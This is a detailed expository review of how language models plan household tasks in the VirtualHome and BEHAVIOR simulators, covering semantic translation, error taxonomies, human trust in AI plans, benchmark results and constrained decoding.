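Three workers judged each plan in the second study, and the majority decided. Brahman and colleagues had selected these workers through a paid qualifying round. Majority voting alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If each of three raters independently had a 66% chance of approving a plan, a majority would approve it 73% of the time.

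The instructions may have mattered more. Brahman and colleagues' general form for rating plans asked separately whether a plan was on topic, in a sensible order and complete, before asking about its overall quality. Such questions draw attention to missing or misplaced steps, while a request for a first intuition does not. Brahman and colleagues do not state whether they used the same form for the household plans.

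The plans also differed, because Brahman and colleagues could not exactly reproduce GPT-3's outputs, so the 48-point drop cannot be attributed to the raters alone. Still, the drop makes the 2022 correctness scores look less reliable, at least for translated plans. Brahman and colleagues did not rate GPT-3's untranslated plans for the household tasks, so their study has no figure to compare with the 77.86%.

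### When people use a model's plan themselves

A rater loses nothing by approving a bad plan, but Valmeekam and colleagues ran a trial in which mistakes cost participants money. Participants planned how to rearrange coloured blocks into given stacks, moving one block at a time. In a preliminary study, 39 of 50 people had managed this without help.

In the trial, 49 people worked alone and 48 saw a plan from GPT-4, which solved only about a third of such problems by itself. The second group's instructions included a warning that the AI could make mistakes. Everyone started with a 50-cent bonus. They gained another dollar if their plan succeeded and lost the 50 cents if it failed.

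The suggestions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.22), time taken (p = 0.92) or self-reported mental workload (p = 0.52). Three of the 48 participants accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

The groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy, so the trial does not show that the suggestions had no effect. Still, few participants were fooled. Unlike the household raters, the participants had the complete rules, a short problem and a reason to check each move.

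*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found much less scepticism among people using an AI assistant for everyday errands. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers divided 248 participants into four groups of about 60, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could supervise its execution. Each participant worked through six tasks and answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5.

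Two of the groups could not edit the plans, so everyone in them judged the same six. The table shows the share of participants who trusted each plan, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Plan quality | Trusted it, automatic execution | Trusted it, supervised execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 80% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 89% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 97% |
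| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 97% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 84% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 81% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, and the same percentage trusted the good ones. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust and plan quality was only 0.056. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious of them.

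The currency task closely resembles the household problem. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second transaction. A person following the plan would have made both. Most participants trusted the plan, even though they had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial. The plan failed every time it was run in the two groups that could not edit it.

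When nobody intervened, the flawed credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was less of a mistake than its quality rating suggests. The trip plan was faultless but succeeded only 6% of the time, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request.

Letting people edit the plans helped little. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." On the currency task, editing raised success from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also changed plans that had nothing wrong with them. On the alarm task, success was lower in the two groups that edited (75% and 82%) than in the two that didn't (95% and 89%).

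He et al. suggest that people trusted the bad plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include badly written plans for comparison.

Years after GPT-3.5-turbo, people still have trouble checking what AI agents do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed the steps of a computer-using agent missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming. Its 36 participants worked with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had hidden defects. They were often highly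 confident when they missed the hidden defects.

Asking people a specific question about a plan may work better than showing them more of it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to mental workload, but participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

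## Why plausible steps fail when executed

Some steps fail because their wording doesn't match any command in the simulator. Others use a valid command, but the house is not in the state the command requires. Mismatched wording made most of GPT-3's plans fail in 2022, but it causes far fewer failures when the prompt lists the permitted commands. Failures that depend on the state of the house have persisted longer.

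### Wording that matches no command

VirtualHome's 42 actions, combined with the objects they can apply to, give 47,522 permitted steps, according to Huang and colleagues. A step that matches none of them cannot run, however clear it is to a person. One of their examples, "microwave the chocolate milk", fails because VirtualHome has no action called "microwave" and no object called "chocolate milk". In the human plan for "Make popcorn", the character heats the food by opening the microwave, putting the food in, closing the door and switching the microwave on.

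Verbs can be ambiguous too. Somebody who writes "open TV" means "switch on TV", but VirtualHome also has an "open" command for things like fridges and cabinets. Other steps differ from the template by a word. GPT-3's plan for "Wash teeth" includes "Turn on faucet", where the template uses "switch on", and its plan for "Feed me" includes "Sit at table", where the template uses "sit on". Even "Take shoes off" fails, because the template puts the object after "take off".

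A single step may also contain several actions. For the task "Put away groceries", GPT-3 wrote "Grab milk and eggs", but "grab" takes only one object. For "Change sheets and pillow cases", its plan included the task's own name as one step, which would need a whole series of commands.

Sometimes a step fails because the house lacks the object it names. In GPT-3's plan for "Hang keys", the character goes to a key hook. In the human-written plan, the character puts the keys in a bowl instead, probably because the menu had no hook.

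The environment may also lack the action. GPT-3's plan for "Leave home" ends with "Drive to work", but VirtualHome has no similar command. For ordering pizza, Huang and colleagues expected a model to have the character search for a pizza shop and check out a shopping cart. As with "Browse internet", the closest actions in VirtualHome are switching on a computer and typing, and rewording the steps cannot supply the missing actions.

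Of the first ten GPT-3 plans in the paper's appendix, eight contain at least one step that fits no template. In several, one such step only restates the task, which may have helped convince the raters but also stopped the plan from running. The other two plans are "Read", which copies the example, and "Breakfast". Every step of "Breakfast" fits a template, but the character pours cereal and milk without picking up either.

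### A plan for fetching milk

GPT-3's plan for "Give milk to cat" has a similar gap. The table shows how the plan would run in an imaginary house where the fridge is closed, the cat is in the living room and a bowl is on the kitchen counter. Under simplified rules, the character must be next to an object to use it and must hold whatever it pours or puts down.

| Step | What must be true first | Character is at | Fridge | In hand | Result |
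|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to kitchen | – | Kitchen door | Closed | Nothing | Runs |
| 2. Walk to fridge | – | Fridge | Closed | Nothing | Runs |
| 3. Open fridge | Next to fridge, fridge closed | Fridge | Open | Nothing | Runs |
| 4. Grab milk | Next to milk, fridge open, a hand free | Fridge | Open | Milk | Runs |
| 5. Walk to cat | – | Cat | Open | Milk | Runs |
| 6. Pour milk into bowl | Holding milk, next to bowl | Cat | Open | Milk | **Fails: the bowl is in the kitchen** |
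| 7. Put bowl on floor | Holding bowl | – | – | – | Not reached |
| 8. Walk away from cat | – | – | – | – | Not reached |

Step 6 is the first whose precondition fails. A person following the plan would bring the bowl without being told. If the bowl were already beside the cat, step 6 would run, so the same plan can work in one house and fail in another. Adding "Walk to bowl" and "Grab bowl" after step 4 would repair steps 6 and 7. The plan would still not be executable in VirtualHome, because no command matches "Walk away from cat".

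Li and colleagues wrote a program that sorts failures like this one. It checks whether the object allows the action, then whether the action's effect is already in place, and then whether the preconditions hold. If a precondition does not hold, the program checks whether it held earlier in the run.

| Error | What the program finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance error | The object does not allow the action | "Open shelf", when the shelf has no door |
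| Additional step | The effect is already in place | "Open fridge", when the fridge is open |
| Missing step | The precondition has not held at any point in the run | "Grab milk", when nobody has opened the fridge |
| Wrong order | The precondition held earlier but no longer does | "Grab milk", after the character has closed the fridge again |

Li and colleagues label a step "wrong order" if a condition it needs was met earlier in the plan but no longer holds. Plans that lose track of what is open, held or switched on mostly fall into this category. GPT-3's plan for putting away groceries does so because the refrigerator door was open earlier, though a person might say the plan lacks a step for reopening it. In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, the character has to plug in a light while holding a novel in one hand and glasses in the other, though both hands were free earlier.

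### Reporting bias

People rarely write down what everybody knows. A story might mention that somebody got the milk from the fridge, but probably not that they opened the door first. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this *reporting bias* as a problem for programs that collect facts from text, because how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens.

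A language model inherits the bias because it is trained to predict text. Suppose 100 written accounts describe somebody taking milk from a closed fridge, and only five mention opening the door. A model that predicts these accounts well will give the step of opening the door a probability of about 5% at that point, although somebody opened the door all 100 times. Training on more text of the same kind would make this estimate more accurate but wouldn't raise it.

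A detailed example in the prompt can reduce the effect, because GPT-3 tended to match the example's level of detail. In GPT-3's plans for "Feed me", "Put away groceries" and "Give milk to cat", the character opens the refrigerator before taking anything out for the first time. The steps the plans omit are often less obvious, such as fetching the bowl.

Li and colleagues found signs of reporting bias in newer models. They asked models to turn the task "serving a meal" into an exact description of the final state. The correct answer had the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table, but GPT-4o and many other models put the chicken directly on the table, which is how people describe it when they speak loosely. For "cleaning sneakers", the models left out that the shoes should end up on the floor.

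These answers are consistent with reporting bias, but Li and colleagues did not examine the training text. The result also depends on what the annotators chose to require. For example, a request to clean some sneakers does not clearly imply that they belong on the floor afterwards.

*NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a planning competition, concludes that the leading models have the general knowledge but fail to follow the simulator's constraints, which it calls a "human-simulator mismatch".

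### Which errors remain when the model knows the commands

Li and colleagues' benchmark, Embodied Agent Interface, gives the most detailed count of these errors. In 2024 they tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They used VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, another household simulator, whose tasks are longer and whose rules are stricter. The benchmark tests four abilities:

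- *Goal interpretation* is turning a request into a formal goal.
- *Subgoal decomposition* is listing the intermediate states on the way to the goal.
- *Action sequencing* is listing the actions themselves.
- *Transition modelling* is writing out the preconditions and effects of each action.

Each test supplies correct inputs for the other parts of the problem, so a model that misreads requests can still do well at action sequencing. The prompt for the action sequencing test contains the goal, the starting state of the relevant objects, and the names of the available actions. GPT-3 had none of this information in 2022, except any commands in its one example.

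In their summary, Li and colleagues report 45.2% "trajectory feasibility errors", meaning plans that cannot run, with 19.5% missing steps and 14.2% additional steps. They do not say there what these are percentages of, and simple averages of their detailed results do not reproduce them. With the two simulators weighted equally, about 44% of the action sequences failed to run, close to the reported 45.2%, but missing steps come to 27.5%, well above the reported 19.5%.

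The detailed results are easier to interpret because their percentages are shares of tasks. The table below shows the action sequencing results, averaged over the 18 models. Each failed plan appears once, under the error that stopped it.

| Outcome | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| The plan ran | 65.5% | 46.2% |
| Missing step | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Action or object name not in the environment | 8.6% | 3.2% |
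| Unreadable format | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Wrong number of objects for the action | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Affordance error | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Wrong order | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Missing steps caused about six in ten plan failures in both simulators. Wording still mattered, but much less than in 2022, because the models had the list of names and most of them kept to it.

The table omits additional steps because Li and colleagues counted them separately, and a redundant step apparently did not make a run count as failed. These steps affected only 3% to 4% of action sequences, but they were much more common when models listed intermediate states in VirtualHome, averaging 17.7%. Some goals there were already true at the start, and the models included them anyway.

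The number of missing steps depends partly on what the simulator checks. VirtualHome lets a character wash something without holding a cleaning tool, while BEHAVIOR requires the tool for a similar action. A plan that omits the cloth can therefore run in VirtualHome and fail in BEHAVIOR. In BEHAVIOR, models also planned to take things out of closed containers without opening them first, even when the prompt included a warning about this.

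The best model differed between the simulators. In BEHAVIOR, 91% of o1-preview's plans ran, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 69%. In VirtualHome, 72.5% of o1-preview's plans ran, compared with 84.6% for Mistral Large. Steps were missing from 12.1% of o1-preview's VirtualHome plans, about the same share as for Mistral Large, so the difference came mainly from unknown names (11.5%) and unreadable output (6.6%). Li and colleagues suggest that some models "overthink" short tasks and act on irrelevant objects, but the error counts are at least as much evidence of trouble with names and format.

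### Small error rates over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If each step independently has a chance p of success, a plan of n steps runs with probability pⁿ. By this estimate, GPT-3's chance of success was about 77% per step, but even at 95%, fewer than half of 15-step plans would run.

| Chance that each step runs | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 27% | 7% | 2% |
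| 95% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The formula, applied to the 2024 averages, suggests that task length could explain most of the gap between the two simulators. The reference plans average 8.76 steps in VirtualHome and 14.6 in BEHAVIOR. At those lengths, the shares of plans that ran imply a success rate of about 95% per step in both simulators. For o1-preview, however, the implied rate is 96.4% in VirtualHome and 99.4% in BEHAVIOR, so length cannot be the whole explanation. These estimates also use the lengths of the reference plans, and the models' own plans may be longer or shorter.

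Steps are only approximately independent, because errors tend to cluster in certain plans. Suppose half of a model's ten-step plans copy a working example and always run, while the other half contain an unknown command and always fail. Under the formula, each step would have a 93% chance of running, and only a quarter of twenty-step plans would succeed. But if the same pattern held for longer plans, half of them would still run.

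Some kinds of step are also more likely to fail than others. "Walk to kitchen" has hardly any preconditions, whereas "Pour milk into bowl" depends on several earlier steps. And a model that writes "turn on" instead of "switch on" will probably repeat the error in every plan that involves a tap or a lamp.

Using the average plan length introduces another error. If each step had a 77% chance of running, about 7% of ten-step plans would run in full. If half the plans had five steps and half had fifteen, the average would still be ten, but 14.5% would run in full. The formula therefore overestimates each step's reliability when plans vary in length, and GPT-3's true rate may have been somewhat below 77%.

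One omission can also invalidate several later steps. If a plan leaves out "Open fridge", the character cannot grab the milk, pour it or put it on the table. Adding that step would make all three possible.

### Can models predict what an action requires and changes?

A model may leave out a step because it does not know the precondition, or because it knows the precondition but did not apply it when writing the plan. Li and colleagues' test of transition modelling helps distinguish these two causes. The model receives an action's name and must write the action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. A program compares the answer with rules written by experts.

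The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the model's conditions that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct conditions that the model included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose "grab milk" has four preconditions: the character is next to the milk, the milk is something the character can pick up, the milk is not in a closed container, and the character has a free hand. If a model lists only the first two and adds that the light must be on, its precision is 67%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 57%.

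The best F1 scores in 2024 were 48.9% in VirtualHome, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 69.5% in BEHAVIOR, by o1-preview. For "grab", few models included the conditions that the object must not be in a closed container or that the character's hands must not both be full. The unopened fridge example violates the first condition. So at least when asked for the rules directly, most models left out the same conditions that were missing from their plans.

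Scores were lowest for relations such as holding, where no model exceeded 11.8% in VirtualHome. Yet o1-preview reached 83.5% for this type of relation in BEHAVIOR. The difficulty may therefore come more from VirtualHome's detailed rules, which treat the left and right hands separately, than from the idea of holding something.

Li and colleagues also gave the models' rules to a conventional planning program and counted how often it found a plan. This score can be misleading because leaving out preconditions makes planning easier. If the rules don't require an open fridge, the planner can send the character straight to the milk, and the resulting plan will fail in the simulator. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an F1 of only 34.1% in VirtualHome, but the planner found a plan with its rules in 91.9% of cases.

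### Results since 2024

The competition that Bao and colleagues describe repeated all four tests in late 2025, with 58 teams and 4,745 hidden task instructions. The organisers also ran Gemini-2.5-Pro zero-shot for comparison. The table shows its results next to those of the top two teams.

| System | Weights changed for the task | Plans that ran, VirtualHome | Plans that ran, BEHAVIOR | F1 for action rules, VirtualHome | F1 for action rules, BEHAVIOR |
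|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 81.9% | 80.0% | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| SingaX (second place) | No | 92.0% | 91.0% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| AxisTilted2 (first place) | Yes | 94.3% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

In BEHAVIOR, 54% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's plans ran in 2024, and Gemini-2.5-Pro later did much better. In VirtualHome, the newer model's share of plans that ran was slightly below the older model's 83.6%, but the tasks were different, so this does not show that the newer model was worse. Gemini-2.5-Pro's F1 for action rules was also no better than the best scores from the year before.

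SingaX shows how much a frozen model can gain from being told the simulator's rules. It ran trial plans through the official scoring program, collected the error messages and had GPT-5 turn them into general instructions, such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting". It then added these instructions to the prompt for Qwen, Gemini and GPT models, and used another model to choose the best answer. F1 for action rules was more than twice Gemini-2.5-Pro's in VirtualHome. The whole gain cannot be credited to the instructions, because SingaX also used several models. Still, an F1 above 98% with no training strongly suggests that many of the earlier errors came from not knowing the simulator's particular rules.

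AxisTilted2 used fine-tuning instead. The team had a larger model, such as GPT-5-mini, draft an answer, ran the answer through the scoring program and returned any errors for correction, up to eight times. They then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. In BEHAVIOR, a model with 0.6 billion weights completed 98% of the action-sequencing tasks. It probably contains much less everyday knowledge than Gemini-2.5-Pro, but it had learned what the simulator requires.

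Both teams had a program that reported which rule a plan had broken, and the hidden tasks were new tasks that followed the same rules. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such error reports to learn from, so the zero-shot result may better predict how well its plans would work there.

Two 2026 studies that did not use the competition's methods found room for improvement. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in VirtualHome and found that only 25.8% of the conditions and effects it predicted were correct. Combining several sampled answers raised this to 57.6%. *ReCAPA*, which introduces a planning method meant to stop one error from leading to others, reports an F1 of 64.9% for action rules in VirtualHome. In BEHAVIOR, 84% of the method's plans ran, compared with 91% for o1-preview in 2024.

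Predicting an action's effects can help a model choose what to do next, but only if the prediction is good. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) by having Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an openly available model, choose actions in recorded text-based tasks, including household tasks from AlfWorld. The model received no forecast of an action's effects, an unreliable forecast or a perfect one. Compared with no forecast, perfect forecasts increased the share of actions that matched the recorded ones, while unreliable forecasts lowered it.

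To filter out bad forecasts, Zhang and colleagues withheld any whose mean log probability was too low. Huang and colleagues had used the same measure to choose among GPT-3's plans, and it has the same weakness here, because a likely sentence can still be false. "You pick up the milk" is likely to follow "grab milk" even when the milk is in a closed fridge.

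## Converting free text into actions the environment accepts

Huang and colleagues used *semantic translation* to fix the wording of GPT-3's plans without changing its weights. Software replaced each step with the permitted step closest in meaning. They also added each replacement to the prompt before GPT-3 generated the next step, and chose the prompt's example to suit the task. With all three changes, most plans ran, but raters judged fewer of them correct than they did GPT-3's unmodified plans.

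### Finding the closest permitted step

The method starts from a list of all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome accepts, written in plain English. A second, much smaller language model, Sentence-RoBERTa, converts each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentence-RoBERTa's developers trained it to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. The software computes the 47,522 embeddings in advance, so each new phrase from GPT-3 requires computing only one more.

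To compare a phrase â with a permitted step aₑ, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings, f(â) and f(aₑ):

C(f(â), f(aₑ)) = f(â) · f(aₑ) / (‖f(â)‖ ‖f(aₑ)‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, pictured as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the phrases they represent have little in common. "Turn on faucet" and "Switch on faucet" should therefore have a high cosine similarity, even without a rule that equates the two verbs.

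The choice of sentence embedding model made little difference. With two sizes each of Sentence-BERT and Sentence-RoBERTa, between 68% and 79% of plans ran. This fell to about 47% when Huang and colleagues instead averaged word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

### Translating while the plan is being written

Software could translate a finished plan, but GPT-3 would have written the later steps to follow earlier ones that no longer exist. Huang and colleagues instead alternated between writing and translating:

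1. GPT-3 writes k candidate phrases for the next step.
2. The software scores the permitted steps against these phrases.
3. The step with the highest score joins the plan and the prompt.
4. GPT-3 continues from the new prompt.

The chosen step is

aₑ* = argmax over aₑ of [ max over â of C(f(â), f(aₑ)) + β · P_θ(â) ]

The second term penalizes phrases to which GPT-3 assigned low probability. P_θ(â) is the mean log probability of the phrase's tokens, the same measure used earlier to rank whole plans, and the weight β was 0.3.

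Suppose the task is "Give milk to cat", the character has just walked to the fridge, and k is three. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Phrase from GPT-3 | Mean log probability | Closest permitted step | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take out the milk | −0.2 | Grab milk | 0.84 | 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78 |
| Open fridge | −0.9 | Open fridge | 1.00 | 1.00 − 0.27 = 0.73 |
| Pour a saucer of milk | −0.5 | Pour milk into bowl | 0.71 | 0.71 − 0.15 = 0.56 |

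The software chooses "Grab milk" because GPT-3 gave its phrase a higher probability, even though "Open fridge" perfectly matches a permitted step. It adds "Grab milk" to the prompt, and GPT-3 continues as if the character had the milk. If the fridge is closed, the plan has already failed. The score combines probability and similarity to a permitted step, and neither depends on the state of the house, so the simulator will recognise the translated step but may not be able to run it.

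The plan ends when the best score falls below a threshold ε, when more than half of the candidate phrases are empty, or when it reaches a maximum length. An empty phrase means that GPT-3 generated no further step. The threshold is for steps such as "Drive to work", for which even the closest VirtualHome command may be absurd. Huang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

### Choosing a similar example

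The software uses the same embeddings to select the example for the prompt. It picks the demonstration task T whose name is most similar to the new task's name Q, as measured by C(f(T), f(Q)). For "Apply lotion", it picked "Shave".

A related plan can show GPT-3 how VirtualHome handles that kind of activity. For ordering pizza, an example in which the character switches on a computer and types is more useful than one about reading a novel. But choosing a related plan requires a collection of working plans for the same environment, in this case people's plans for 204 tasks. Huang and colleagues call this weak supervision. The model is still frozen, but it gets more help than it would from a single fixed example.

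Similar tasks can also have very different plans. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) reports that choosing examples with similar problems can therefore mislead a model. Choosing examples with similar action sequences instead raised accuracy by about 11 to 40 percentage points on various planning tasks and required 27.3% fewer examples on average.

### Scores after translation

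The table compares the models' free-text plans with plans from the full method. It also includes the smaller GPT-3 model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written programs.

| Source of plans | Executability | LCS similarity | Correctness (standard error) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, own words | 18.07% | 16.97% | 64.87% (5.41) | 7.22 |
| Codex 12B, translated | 78.57% | 24.72% | 54.88% (5.90) | 7.13 |
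| GPT-3 175B, own words | 7.79% | 17.82% | 77.86% (6.42) | 9.72 |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73.05% | 24.09% | 66.13% (8.38) | 7.36 |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | 66.07% | 34.08% | 64.92% (5.96) | – |

The paper's headline result, an increase in executability "from 18% to 79%", is for Codex. GPT-3's executability started lower and rose slightly more, by 65 percentage points compared with 60 for Codex.

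Shorter plans explain little of the increase in the share of plans that ran. Codex's plans stayed about the same length. GPT-3's became more than two steps shorter on average, but 73.05% of them ran at an average length of 7.36 steps, which implies that each step had about a 96% chance of running. At that rate, about 66% of plans would still run at the original length.

Fine-tuning produced fewer runnable plans than translation, but the plans were much closer to human ones. Fine-tuning also raised correctness, whereas translation lowered it for both models it was used with. A list of permitted steps gives a model the simulator's vocabulary, and training on complete programs also shows it which steps people combine for a task. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuned model was not one of the two that Huang and colleagues combined with translation.

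They also removed each component of the method in turn.

| Version | Codex executability | Codex LCS | GPT-3 executability | GPT-3 LCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.57% | 24.72% | 73.05% | 24.09% |
| No translation | 31.49% | 22.53% | 36.04% | 24.31% |
| Fixed example | 50.86% | 22.84% | 60.82% | 22.92% |
| Translation only after the plan is finished | 55.19% | 24.43% | 40.10% | 24.98% |

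Without translation, GPT-3's plans still ran 36% of the time, compared with under 8% for the basic prompt. The main remaining difference was the choice of example, so a suitable example apparently raised the rate considerably by itself. Translating GPT-3's finished plans added only four percentage points. Most of the benefit of translation came from adding each translated step to the prompt before the model generated the next.

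The example is a more likely cause of the rise in LCS similarity than the translated steps, because GPT-3's similarity score was just as high without translation and Codex's was only about two points lower. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to the translated steps, which follow the same syntax as people's programs. Raters did not judge the partial versions of the method, so it is unclear how much each component contributed to the fall in correctness.

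### Why correctness fell

Correctness dropped by 10 points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3. If the ratings before and after were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 8 and 11 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the plans in the paper's appendix do show real faults.

Huang and colleagues found that translation handled compound steps badly. No single command corresponds to "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", so the closest match has to leave something out. The translated plan for "Wash teeth" ends after the character turns on the tap and picks up a toothbrush.

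Other plans also stop too early. "Make popcorn" ends with an open, empty microwave, and "Organize pantry" consists of walking to the pantry and finding it. Huang and colleagues may have encouraged this by choosing their settings partly for executability, since a plan that ends before its first impossible step counts as executable.

A permitted step can also be wrong for the task. The translated plan for "Pick up toys" is to find a toy, turn to it, point at it and wash it. The same four verbs make up the entire plans for "Brush teeth", "Put on your shoes", "Grab things" and a task about emptying pockets. They also open two of the human-written plans in the appendix, one with a towel and one with a mop. GPT-3 probably copied a similar plan from the collection of examples, though a poor match during translation could also have produced the washing step. If GPT-3 did copy the plan, the choice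 of example was at fault, and the steps passed through translation because all of them are permitted.

Huang and colleagues point out that VirtualHome lacks some of the actions and objects that the tasks require, which also limits the plans people write. This is a fair explanation for the results on "Draw picture", where the human plan ends before any drawing happens and the translated plan has the character touch, pull and push an existing picture.

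Some translated plans fail even though the environment accepts the steps the task requires. The human plan for the toy task puts three toys in a filing cabinet using only permitted steps. For "Take shoes off", the translated plan ends at "Find shoes", although "Take off shoes" is a valid command and appears in the human plan.

The overall ratings are harder to interpret. People's plans, written with the same commands, scored only four points higher than translated GPT-3's, which is consistent with the vocabulary being the main limit. But Brahman and colleagues' raters rated people's plans far higher, and a shared vocabulary cannot explain a gap that large.

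Translation improved some plans. For "Change clothes", GPT-3's free-text plan has the character pick up clothes, sit on a chair and then "change clothes". In the translated plan, the character opens a dresser, puts on pants and a shirt, and closes the dresser.

### When nothing on the list is close enough

When a step has no good match, prompting the model again is less crude than ending the plan. The service robot in *Dobby* (2023), which runs on GPT-4, also matches steps to actions by embedding similarity. If the best match falls below a threshold, the software sends GPT-4 an error message and prompts it again. The software then postpones any action whose preconditions do not yet hold, which can repair a plan with the right steps in the wrong order.

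*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) replaces the embeddings with GPT-4, which receives the free-text step and a list of candidate actions. GPT-4 can decline to translate, and its instructions include an example, putting a mashed apple on a plate, where the correct response is that translation is not possible. If an action lacks a necessary detail, such as which object to use, the planning model gets an error message and rewrites the plan. These methods require extra model calls, but they avoid the tradeoff between a bad match and an unfinished plan.

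### Blocking invalid steps during generation

Software can also prevent a model from writing an invalid step. In *constrained decoding*, before the model chooses each token, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to permitted output to zero. If the only permitted steps that begin with "Open" are "Open fridge" and "Open dresser", the model has to follow "Open" with "fridge" or "dresser".

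*Grounded Decoding* (2023) combines the language model's probability for each token with a score from other models that represent the robot's surroundings and abilities. This makes unsuitable steps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A strict rule about wording can make plans much worse. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied constraints to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on Li and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows their results for VirtualHome action sequences.

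| Method | Plans that ran | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no constraints | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Constraints on names and format only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Constraints on preconditions and the goal as well | 97.7% | 90.4% |
| The same constraints, searched without a language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |

When constrained only on names and format, the model tended to write the shortest valid plan, which ran without error but achieved nothing. In a related test where models list intermediate states, its entire answer for turning on a light was that the character is next to the light, which was already true at the start.

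The full method avoids this by looking ahead. If α stands for all the constraints, including the goal, the probability of the next token xₜ becomes

p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, α) ∝ p_LM(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · p(α | x₍≤ₜ₎)

The probability of each next token depends on two factors, the language model's usual probability and an estimate of how likely the finished plan is to meet every constraint if it continues with that token. If the plan must turn on a light, for example, ending it before the light is on gets a probability of zero. Checking wording and preconditions together would have taken 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduced this to under 2 gigabytes by checking the wording at every token and the preconditions only once per action.

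A search through the same constraints reached the goal in 83.8% of cases without a language model, so the model accounts for only part of the method's success. The method also depends on how complete the rules are. VirtualHome prompts contain enough information to encode 82% of the preconditions, compared with 24% in BEHAVIOR. For BEHAVIOR, Yidou-Weng and colleagues had to add rules from a published catalogue of objects. In that environment, 89% of Llama's constrained plans ran, but only 34% reached the goal, and the rules rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans. Without constraints, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal in 74% of BEHAVIOR tasks and 87.9% of VirtualHome tasks.

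Sathi and Tiwari (2026), in *ORDER*, also found that constraining a model's output too tightly can do harm. When small fine-tuned models wrote robot programs called behaviour trees, constraining every token with a grammar made the programs worse, but fixing only the opening of the output helped the models produce usable ones.

Constrained decoding also requires access to the model's token probabilities during generation. According to *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026), hosted model services often limit this kind of control. Semantic translation works with any model that returns text, although the 2022 version also used the probabilities of the finished phrases.

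### Combining exploration, constraints and search

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces preconditions and also determines the state of the house on its own. It uses Qwen3.5, a family of open models that can process images, without additional training.

In the first phase, the model explores the house from the character's viewpoint. It can only go somewhere, open or close something, look more closely, or finish. A control program keeps a list of established facts, such as "the wineglass is on the kitchen table". It accepts a claim about where an object is only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. The model's expectations can therefore guide its search for an object, but they are not enough on their own to establish where the object is.

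The second phase uses no images. The model gets the list of facts and the goal, and writes a plan under rules in PDDL that define each action's preconditions and effects. If s is the current state and u is the part of an action written so far, the permitted next tokens are

C(s, u) = { v : u followed by v begins an action whose preconditions hold in s }

When the character stands at a closed fridge, "open fridge" is available but "grab milk" is not. After the model writes "open fridge", the software updates the state and "grab milk" becomes available. The fixed list of 47,522 steps from 2022 always contained both.

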